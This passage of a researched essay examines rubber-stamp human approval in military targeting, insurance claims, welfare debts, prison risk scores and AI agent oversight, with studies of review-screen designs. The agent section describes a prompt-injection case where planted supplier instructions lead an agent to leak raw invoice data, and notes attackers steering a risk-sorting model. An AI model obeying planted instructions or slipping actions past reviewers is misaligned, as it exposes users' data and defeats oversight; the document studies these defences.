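An army can have a written requirement to examine each target while its officers habitually approve targets in 20 seconds. Several officers described this practice, which is good evidence that some reviews were that short, but their testimony can't establish how common such reviews were across the army. The time stamps on the files would show that. Lavender's reported use differs from Maven's in Minab. The officers described judging individuals by patterns of behaviour, whereas the school was a building that anyone could look up.

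### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Rushed human approvals caused deaths long before language models existed. Patriot, a US air-defence system, tracks objects by radar and classifies them as aircraft or missiles. Its crew can set it to fire automatically or to wait for their approval.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several contributing causes, including a failure in the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly and overly broad software criteria. It also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising general types of threat and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably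 have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

Ten days later, another battery's system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready, and killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. The first crew had an approval step and used it badly, whereas the people involved in the second case seem to have wrongly believed that they still had one.

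The crews' task was harder because real threats were rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft in the war and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, crews would see about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. The Board found in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

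The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a far better reason to hurry than the planners of a first-day target list, because waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile. They also could not have prepared for that particular decision the week before. Giving the operator more control helps in such a case only if the operator has information that the software lacks, or has practised recognising its mistakes.

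### Early Maven in Syria and Somalia

The US military also used Project Maven's first software in urgent decisions. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports that a survivor said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

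In this case the software worked as its makers intended and detected something that people had overlooked. But detecting a vehicle near a raid does not establish who is in it. Each extra detection gives a commander another decision to make, often in the middle of a fight, but gives no extra time to the people who must identify the occupants.

Shabibi's study, which the monitoring group Airwars published in November 2026, examines US strikes in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm increased after then, and the study found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. This finding counts against the claim that better detection automatically makes strikes safer for civilians.

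The study is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase. The military has not disclosed which strikes Maven assisted, so the study can only compare periods, not strikes with and without it. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and the number of strikes rose sharply in the following years. More strikes under looser rules could have harmed more civilians even without AI. The early software also only picked out objects in images and video, so the results provide little evidence about a platform that ranks targets and proposes attacks.

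### The case for faster targeting

Supporters of Maven can point out that without software, imagery often goes unreviewed. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Software can search those images for military vehicles, but it could also search for civilian sites such as playgrounds.

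Processing data faster can also leave more time for thought. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that before such software, people spent 97% of their time collecting information and 3% analysing it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The Minab case supports part of this argument. An analyst had recorded the changes to the site in a system that nobody had connected to the targeting database, and Maven is meant to connect such systems.

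People also make fatal mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A year earlier, the crew of the USS *Stark* had failed to defend the ship against two missiles from an Iraqi jet, and 37 sailors died. A rule requiring crews to wait longer might have saved the airliner, but it would not have helped the *Stark*. Commanders similarly argue that delay can be dangerous when they are attacking. Klare reports that US officials value Maven's speed because it lets them disable Iranian forces before they can recover, and a launcher that survives for another hour may fire at a city.

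Faster data handling could improve judgement, depending on what an organisation does with the time it saves. If Cukor's estimate held for the Iraq targeting cell, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. A cell of 20 that matched its output would have a third as much time to analyse each target, even if Maven had eliminated all data collection. A cell of 60 would have kept all of the old analysis time and still been less than a thirtieth of the size. The calculation is rough, because Cukor was speaking generally and the 2,000 had various jobs. But it suggests that the saving in staff may have come partly from spending less time judging each target.

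CSIS gives no error rates to support its claim about rigour, and even with the same rigour, more strikes would produce more mistakes. If 1% of approved targets are wrong, 100 strikes a day produce one mistaken strike and 1,000 produce ten. The faster campaign in Iran has not ended the war sooner, which might have reduced the overall harm despite the additional mistakes. Cooper had reportedly told the White House by July that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list, but the fighting continued in late November. Feldstein argues that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

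The argument from delay is strongest for missiles in flight and moving launchers, and it hardly applies to a compound that has stood for years. The Marine Corps manual already allows for this difference. A headquarters could let crews act within a minute against an incoming missile and still require someone to look at a recent image of each building before listing it as a target. Checking 1,000 buildings at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or two weeks for two people working six hours a day.

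Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that just copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He also said that suppliers don't build tools to prevent civilian harm because militaries rarely ask for them.

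## Mass sign-off in health insurance and public administration

Insurers and welfare agencies face pressure for speed because they handle huge numbers of small cases, and each one costs money to examine. When a proper review costs more than the case is worth, the organisation saves money by deciding without one.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former executives said processing such a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many cheap claims without review.

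More than a decade ago, a team at Cigna listed the tests and procedures it would accept for particular illnesses. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compares each claim with that list. Cigna can pay matching claims automatically. Mismatches go to the company's doctors, who, according to former employees, sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

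Internal Cigna documents show that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

A 2014 presentation shows that Cigna was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a full review cost a few hundred dollars, reviewing each claim would have cost more than denying it saved. Requiring a doctor's review had therefore protected patients partly by making small denials unprofitable. Batch signing removed that protection, although a doctor's name still appeared on the letter.

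Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

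In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one, and the published accounts do not describe any machine learning.

### What an average of 1.2 seconds proves

ProPublica does not explain the calculation behind the 1.2-second average. The doctors' totals, if correct, set an upper limit that does not depend on that figure. The doctor with 121,000 denials would have had at most 9.5 seconds for each, even if she had spent every minute of 40 eight-hour days on them. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the totals.

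A doctor can also average 1.2 seconds per claim without looking at every claim. A doctor who takes one minute to sign a batch of 50 has that average, and so does a doctor who studies one claim in 100 for two minutes and signs the other 99 unread. In both cases, almost no patient gets an individual medical judgement.

The denials may still have been correct under Cigna's policies. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor who rechecks the code merely repeats the software's comparison. A doctor could notice that a patient needed the test for a reason the code did not capture, but only by reading the patient's file. At five minutes per file, reviewing 300,000 claims would have required about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months.

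More time would not always have been enough to prevent a wrong denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer overruled both decisions.

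To measure the error rate of PxDx denials, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of them using the patients' files. Neither one reversal nor the appeals as a whole can establish that rate. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unexamined, and those who appeal may have unusually strong cases.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

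Several people insured through Cigna sued the company in California in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) narrowed the case but let it continue. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs also could not challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna presented evidence that the system had not handled their claims and they did not rebut it with evidence of their own.

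On the main question, Judge Drozd sided with the remaining plaintiffs. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this condition because doctors signed the denials. Drozd held that the promise could not mean an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

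At that stage of a case, a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took or whether Cigna broke the law. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The court's schedule at the time set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

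### UnitedHealth and predicted lengths of care

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, another large insurer, concerns software called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the software to deny coverage, although the insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth calls the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise".

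No court has settled that dispute. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explicitly leaves it for later. An earlier ruling allowed claims for breach of contract and good faith to continue, but dismissed several others because federal law overrides the state laws they relied on.

The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the allegation, but UnitedHealth may have changed other policies at the same time, and a higher denial rate doesn't show whether a doctor or the software made each decision.

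The documents that UnitedHealth must now hand over may be more informative. They concern how it trained, evaluated and paid the staff who recommend how much care to cover, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. Even a doctor with an hour for each case would be a poor check on the software if the company penalised doctors for departing from the software's prediction. In August 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

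### Robodebt

The Australian government stopped having officials check individual cases. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared benefit recipients' declared income with tax records. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), officers then reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

Under the Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in 2016, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves. The agency, now called Services Australia, says that when they did not, it calculated some debts by averaging their income over time.

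Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the second half. They correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing. They end up with a debt for benefits they were entitled to.

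The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traced the scheme to a 2015 budget measure meant to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010. It found that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. In an academic case study, Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) say more directly that the government wanted to save labour costs and recover more money. The commission also blamed poor design and the suppression of concerns, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

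Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from income averages until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

Robodebt was simple automation, not modern AI. The inquiry described its rules as "extremely rigid" and fixed until a person changed them, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A lawyer quoted by IDM summed up the inquiry's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". But an official who saw only the averaged income could have confirmed the arithmetic and approved a false debt. To catch the error, the official needed payslips or an employer's records, and the scheme had shifted the work of collecting those to recipients. Recipients who could not find documents from years earlier had no one else to get them.

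### Agreement with a risk score in Catalan prisons

In Catalonia, officials use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend, harm themselves or others, or break the conditions of their sentence. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) describe laboratory experiments they modelled on RisCanvi. They cite research in which officials agreed with the system's score 96.8% of the time, and add that only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend.

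The agreement rate covers all ratings, including the many low ones, and most prisoners with a low rating do not reoffend. The two figures together therefore do not show that officials approve a bad prediction almost every time. Dribia Data Research's audit of the system, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), allows an estimate of how much this matters. For violent reoffending, the full version of RisCanvi gave a high rating to about 28% of those who reoffended and 10% of those who did not. The audit puts the rate of reoffending at roughly 5%. For 1,000 prisoners, these rates give approximately the following numbers.

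| Rating | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 94 | 108 |
| Medium or low | 36 | 856 | 892 |

Officials who agree 96.8% of the time overrule 32 of these 1,000 ratings. With that agreement rate, they could be rejecting 30% of the high ratings, if all 32 are high, or accepting every high rating, if all 32 are medium or low.

It is also unclear how often officials should disagree with the system. In this example, only 13% of prisoners with a high rating reoffend, but that is about three times the rate among other prisoners. An official may be right to treat a high rating as a warning, but would be badly mistaken to think it means the prisoner will probably reoffend. The system does not show officials how often its predictions come true.

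The design of the screen is a better reason for concern. Officials see the system's rating first and then click one button to confirm it or another to change it, so they never record a judgement of their own. To find out whether their review adds anything, researchers would need to know which prisoners' ratings officials overruled and what happened to those prisoners afterwards.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

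Like the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, the main rules for civilian decisions set no minimum review time. They differ in what the reviewer must know and be able to do.

| Rule | Information | Authority | Would a one-second approval pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Power to override or stop the system | Probably not as a routine, but untested |
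| EU data protection law, Article 22 | All relevant data, according to regulators' guidance | Power and competence to change the decision, according to the same guidance | No, the decision would probably count as fully automated |
| California's law on health insurers | The patient's clinical history and circumstances, since 2025 | A licensed and clinically competent professional must decide | No |

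Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14's only numerical minimum is for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, where at least two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. One hurried approval would not necessarily break these rules, but a workload that allowed one second per case would be hard to reconcile with effective oversight.

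These duties do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as decisions on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Even then, they would probably not cover systems like Robodebt or PxDx. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing as high-risk uses in health insurance, but does not mention private insurers' decisions on claims.

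EU data protection law has no such exclusion for simple software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Under regulators' guidance, token human involvement does not exempt a decision from this rule. A one-second approval would therefore not make the decision a human one, but the decision could still be lawful, because the regulation allows fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, subject to safeguards such as the right to contest the result. Further restrictions apply to health data.

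In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to some cases where a person formally makes the decision. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A very high agreement rate could help prove this reliance, although the RisCanvi example shows why a court should also ask which scores people overruled. Prisons are covered by separate data protection rules for criminal justice.

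US state laws are more specific about medical decisions. The California provision in the Cigna case allows only a licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" to refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity. Since January 2025, California has also required that professional to consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, which nobody can do in one second. Arizona now requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement, which rules out batch signing. According to Healthcare Dive, Connecticut requires a "reasonable investigation based on all available information", and a one-second approval would be unlikely to meet that standard too.

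California and Arizona require a clinician only for refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve claims instantly. This keeps most of the speed for approvals, where a mistake costs the insurer money, and reserves doctors' time for refusals, which could hurt the patient. But state laws do not protect every patient, because federal law overrides many of them for private Medicare plans, as in the UnitedHealth case, and for employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

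## Tests of designs that keep approvals meaningful at speed

A law can require reviewers to consider the relevant facts, but their ability to do so depends on what their screen shows and how many cases they get. Researchers have tested several ways to improve both, mostly in short experiments. Other designs are only recommendations so far.

### Showing what an action would complete

In one scenario from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it would break the user's instruction.

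The study's 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. The plainest screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and the auditor would receive it. The reviewer still had to judge whether the user had allowed that.

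| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with the fuller screens also refused more harmless requests, so some of the improvement may be general caution. By a rough estimate from signal detection theory, if people with the plainest screen had refused harmless requests as often as those with the consequence screen, only by being more cautious, their catch rate would have risen from 45% to about 57%. With the consequence screen it was 76%, so most of the gain came from better telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

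The evidence that reviewers need the facts is much stronger than the evidence that arranging them helps. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. A single sentence may leave out too much of such a chain.

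These catch rates are probably higher than people would achieve with the same screens at work. Half the requests in the tests were unsafe, and people miss a larger share of unsafe requests when they are rare.

The statements on the consequence screen were also correct, but software can't guarantee that. The system behind the screen records the commands an agent actually issues and treats each new file as derived from every file that went into it. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless requests. For violations that built up over several steps, its detection rate fell from 86% to 64% when it had access to only part of the agent's activity. A confident statement that omits the dangerous step could reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have read the log. The paper calls for a further study with deliberately wrong statements to test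 this.

### What the extra time buys

At the median times, 100 requests take about 27 minutes with the plainest screen and 55 minutes with the consequence screen. The real totals would probably be higher, because a few long reviews raise the average above the median.

A reviewer with only 27 minutes can examine 49 of the 100 requests on the better screen. Suppose the other 51 go ahead without review. If someone picks the 49 at random, the reviewer catches about 37% of the unsafe requests, less than the 45% they would catch by examining all 100 on the plainest screen. The reviewer catches more with the better screen only if the 49 requests include more than about 59% of the unsafe ones.

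A manager with a fixed time budget therefore shouldn't introduce the better screen without carefully choosing which requests to send for review. Leaving out requests to read ordinary project files might be enough. If nobody can tell in advance which requests are safer, the organisation has to pay for the extra review time or slow the agent down.

### Displays that speed up checking

Faster checking would ease the trade-off between speed and meaningful approval. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

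Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display to make a web agent's work easier to check. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked each mark to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company judged four of the agent's answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

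When people recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But the published averages imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% because nobody using the new display rejected a correct answer.

People also became more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were so few participants, but it has a plausible cause. The researchers based the marks on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a green tick even when that reasoning wrongly treated it as met. The consequence screen avoids this problem because it uses recorded actions instead of the agent's account of them.

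### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to have people form their own opinion before the machine can influence it. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system. In the third case, the system's assessment contradicted the evidence. Of those who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

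The first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43% gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34% in the group that saw the assessment first. Few people adopted the system's answer, but 67 of the 150 chose the middle option, a medium probability of guilt, although the evidence pointed clearly one way. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, produced the same pattern. After seeing the system's assessments, about 30% of each group were right on all three cases that the system got wrong.

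Asking for an early judgement therefore does little if the reviewer can quietly abandon it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide first, the AI should offer a second opinion, and someone else should settle disagreements. They did not test this arrangement, and organisations would lose much of the speed they want from the AI, because a person would have to work through every case unaided.

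A user can't easily predict an agent's next command, but can say beforehand what the agent may touch. A user who has written "only the branches on my own machine" can compare that limit with a command that names the shared server. The consequence screen allows this comparison by quoting the user's original instruction.

A less demanding design shows the machine's answer only when it contradicts the person's. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people, who compared pairs of faces with help from software that was right 92.5% of the time. People's final answers were 93.2% correct, which was slightly better than the software alone and not significantly different from their accuracy when the software's answer was always visible.

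However, they caught fewer of the software's mistakes. When the software was wrong about a pair, people ended up with the same wrong answer about 28% of the time if they always saw its verdict, and 38% of the time if they saw it only after a disagreement. In most of the cases behind the 38% figure, the person had independently made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. In the rest, the person started with the right answer but switched to the software's. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would have had no reason to reject the design that caught fewer mistakes.

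Kokje and colleagues also let 80 people request the advice by pressing a key. Participants requested it on about 27% of pairs, and their overall accuracy did not improve. They tended to follow the advice they requested, probably because they asked for it when they were unsure.

### Forced pauses

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

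In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal and replace it. One design made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, another made them answer before seeing it, and a third showed it only on request.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with these designs and 64% of the time with ordinary explanations. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases with the designs, compared with 8% with ordinary explanations. People who worked without the AI found it 49% of the time, so the designs prevented a little under half of the loss in accuracy from the bad advice. Across all the meals, however, people did no better with the designs than with ordinary explanations, which implies they also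 turned down some good suggestions.

The three designs did not differ significantly, and the main results combine them, so the experiment is weak evidence for a pause on its own. The participants who had to wait could also study the meal before they saw the AI's answer, whereas someone waiting for an "approve" button to become active has already seen the proposal and may look at something else in the meantime. A 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to 100 requests, even if it didn't make reviewers think harder.

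People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the systems they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction may end up with a worse one. The designs also mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who enjoy such thinking least.

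Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" for high-stakes moments. That seems sensible, because people asked this hundreds of times a day would probably start pasting in the same reply.

### Approving plans and choosing checkpoints

Someone who reviews one plan instead of 20 commands can give the plan 20 times as much attention as they could give each command. Claude Code users refuse plans far more often than commands, which suggests that they read the plans. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately.

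The agent may also depart from an approved plan, so software could compare each later action with the plan and ask for approval again when the two differ. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends a similar safeguard for single actions. The screen should show the exact action that will run, and the system should repeat the check if the action's details change after approval.

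Without such checks, the user may not discover a departure until the agent has finished. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end as the dominant practice and models when an agent should stop to ask during a task. To see the trade-off, suppose an agent takes 20 one-minute steps and makes a mistake at a random one. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo 10.5 minutes of work on average. An extra check halfway through reduces this to 5.5 minutes. If that check takes 30 seconds, it saves time on average when more than one task in ten goes wrong, provided the user notices the mistake.

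This calculation puts checks where redoing the work would take longest. To prevent lasting harm, the agent should instead stop just before any step that nobody can undo, even if errors there are rare.

### Routing by risk and reversibility

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends sorting an agent's actions into tiers. The agent can read data without approval, one person approves low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. The reviewer should see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. If nobody answers in time, the system should normally block the action.

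AWS advises against using a language model to sort requests by risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because an attacker could manipulate the model into labeling a dangerous request as low-risk. Fixed rules can't be manipulated this way, but they can miss context. For example, the same command may delete a temporary file or the only copy of a thesis. AWS therefore suggests adding signals such as unusual timing or recent anomalies.

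This is vendor guidance, and AWS gives no trial results. In the closest test, by Yan, routing by a model saved some time but did not lead people to block more overreach.

Yan tested how well a model could sort 120 software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the model's labels let through 14% of the tools the ban should have stopped. When the system sent uncertain cases to a person, 11% could still run without review, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so errors might be less common in ordinary use.

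A dangerous request that never reaches the reviewer has no chance of being caught there:

overall catch rate = share of dangerous requests sent to the reviewer × reviewer's catch rate

For example, if the system sends 86% of dangerous requests to a reviewer who catches 76% of those, the overall catch rate is about 65%. Even a perfect reviewer could not raise it above 86%. To find out what the system misses, someone has to examine a sample of the actions it allowed without review.

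### Delays and undo windows

An organisation can also let an action go ahead but keep it reversible for a while. An email program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, and a storage service can keep deleted files for a month. Neither safeguard takes a reviewer's time unless something looks wrong.

The length of the window matters because someone has to notice the mistake before the window closes. If nobody is watching, a short delay only postpones automatic approval. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong branches, and their owners notice after three days on average, with an equal chance of noticing each day. A one-day window would then save about 28% of the branches, and a seven-day window about 90%.

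Undo windows work only for reversible actions, such as deletions and edits, and they fail if the agent can also erase the backup. Developers recommend undo functions for agents, but none of the experiments above measured how many mistakes people catch with them.

### Seeded tests in routine work

Airports have long used seeded tests, in which software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener then learns whether they missed it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for AI agents, in which an employer plants known errors in an agent's output. They suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer.

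The visual search experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that these tests may improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. The benefit in that experiment was greatest for targets similar to the added ones, so an employer should vary the tests and include inconspicuous mistakes, such as a wrong recipient.

If a reviewer answers 200 requests a day and the employer plants one test in every 100, the reviewer will see 40 tests in 20 working days. At the consequence screen's median time, those tests take about 22 minutes in total. If the reviewer catches 30 of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. That range is too wide to rank individual reviewers, but combining the results from a team of ten would give the team's average catch rate to within about four percentage points.

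The tests also change what they measure. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, one test in every 100 requests makes bad requests 11 times as common. Reviewers may therefore catch more bad requests than they would without the tests, and get worse again if the employer stops testing.

### Workload limits, rotation and second reviewers

A limit on requests per hour should depend on how long a proper review takes. A reviewer who took 33 seconds per request and never paused could answer 108 an hour. If the organisation wants reviewers busy no more than 80% of the time, the limit is 87. With the queueing formula used by Bartolucci and Vivo and the same assumptions as before, the average wait would then be a little over two minutes. The same rule would allow 177 requests an hour with the plainest screen, so a limit set for one screen could be far too high for another.

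This calculation reserves time for each request but doesn't account for reviewers getting tired. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long or high-stakes work, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. Their recommendations draw on wider research into fatigue and automation, not on trials with people who approve agents' actions. Rotation can also cause problems, because a new reviewer may not know whose work is on a branch. A handover note would help, but writing and reading it takes time.

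An organisation can require two people to approve the most serious requests. If each reviewer performed as people did with the consequence screen, and their mistakes were unrelated, unsafe approvals would fall from 24% to 6%. The share of harmless requests refused by at least one reviewer would rise from 14% to 26%, and total review time would double.

Two reviewers' mistakes are probably correlated. In the experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people's first answers were wrong on about 26% of the face pairs that the software got wrong, but only 11% of those it got right. Similarly, two people may find the same cases hard. Each may also take less care because the other will check. Hiding the first reviewer's decision until the second has answered would at least stop the second from copying it.

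Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody approve work they benefit from. A separate reviewer has less reason to want the agent to continue, but usually knows less about the project. Programmers who supervise their own agent know the project but are also tempted to approve its work, so they can practically follow this advice mainly for the few actions that could do lasting damage.

### What to measure, and how people can game it

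An employer needs several measures, because people can improve any one of them without reviewing more carefully.

| Measure | How people can game it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded tests | Reviewers learn to recognise the tests or refuse anything unusual, and managers plant easy ones | Vary the tests and count refusals of harmless requests |
| Time per decision | Reviewers leave a request open while they do something else | See whether they open the evidence, and whether harder requests take longer |
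| Refusals by risk level | Reviewers refuse harmless requests to meet a target, and managers relabel risky actions | Have someone else re-examine a sample of decisions and risk labels |
| Outcomes of refusals | Staff record that the agent stopped without checking what it did next | Compare the refused action with the agent's later actions |

The catch rate on seeded tests is the most direct of these measures, but it needs to be reported with the share of harmless requests refused. A reviewer who catches every test by refusing half of all harmless requests makes the system too slow to use, and colleagues will soon look for ways around it.

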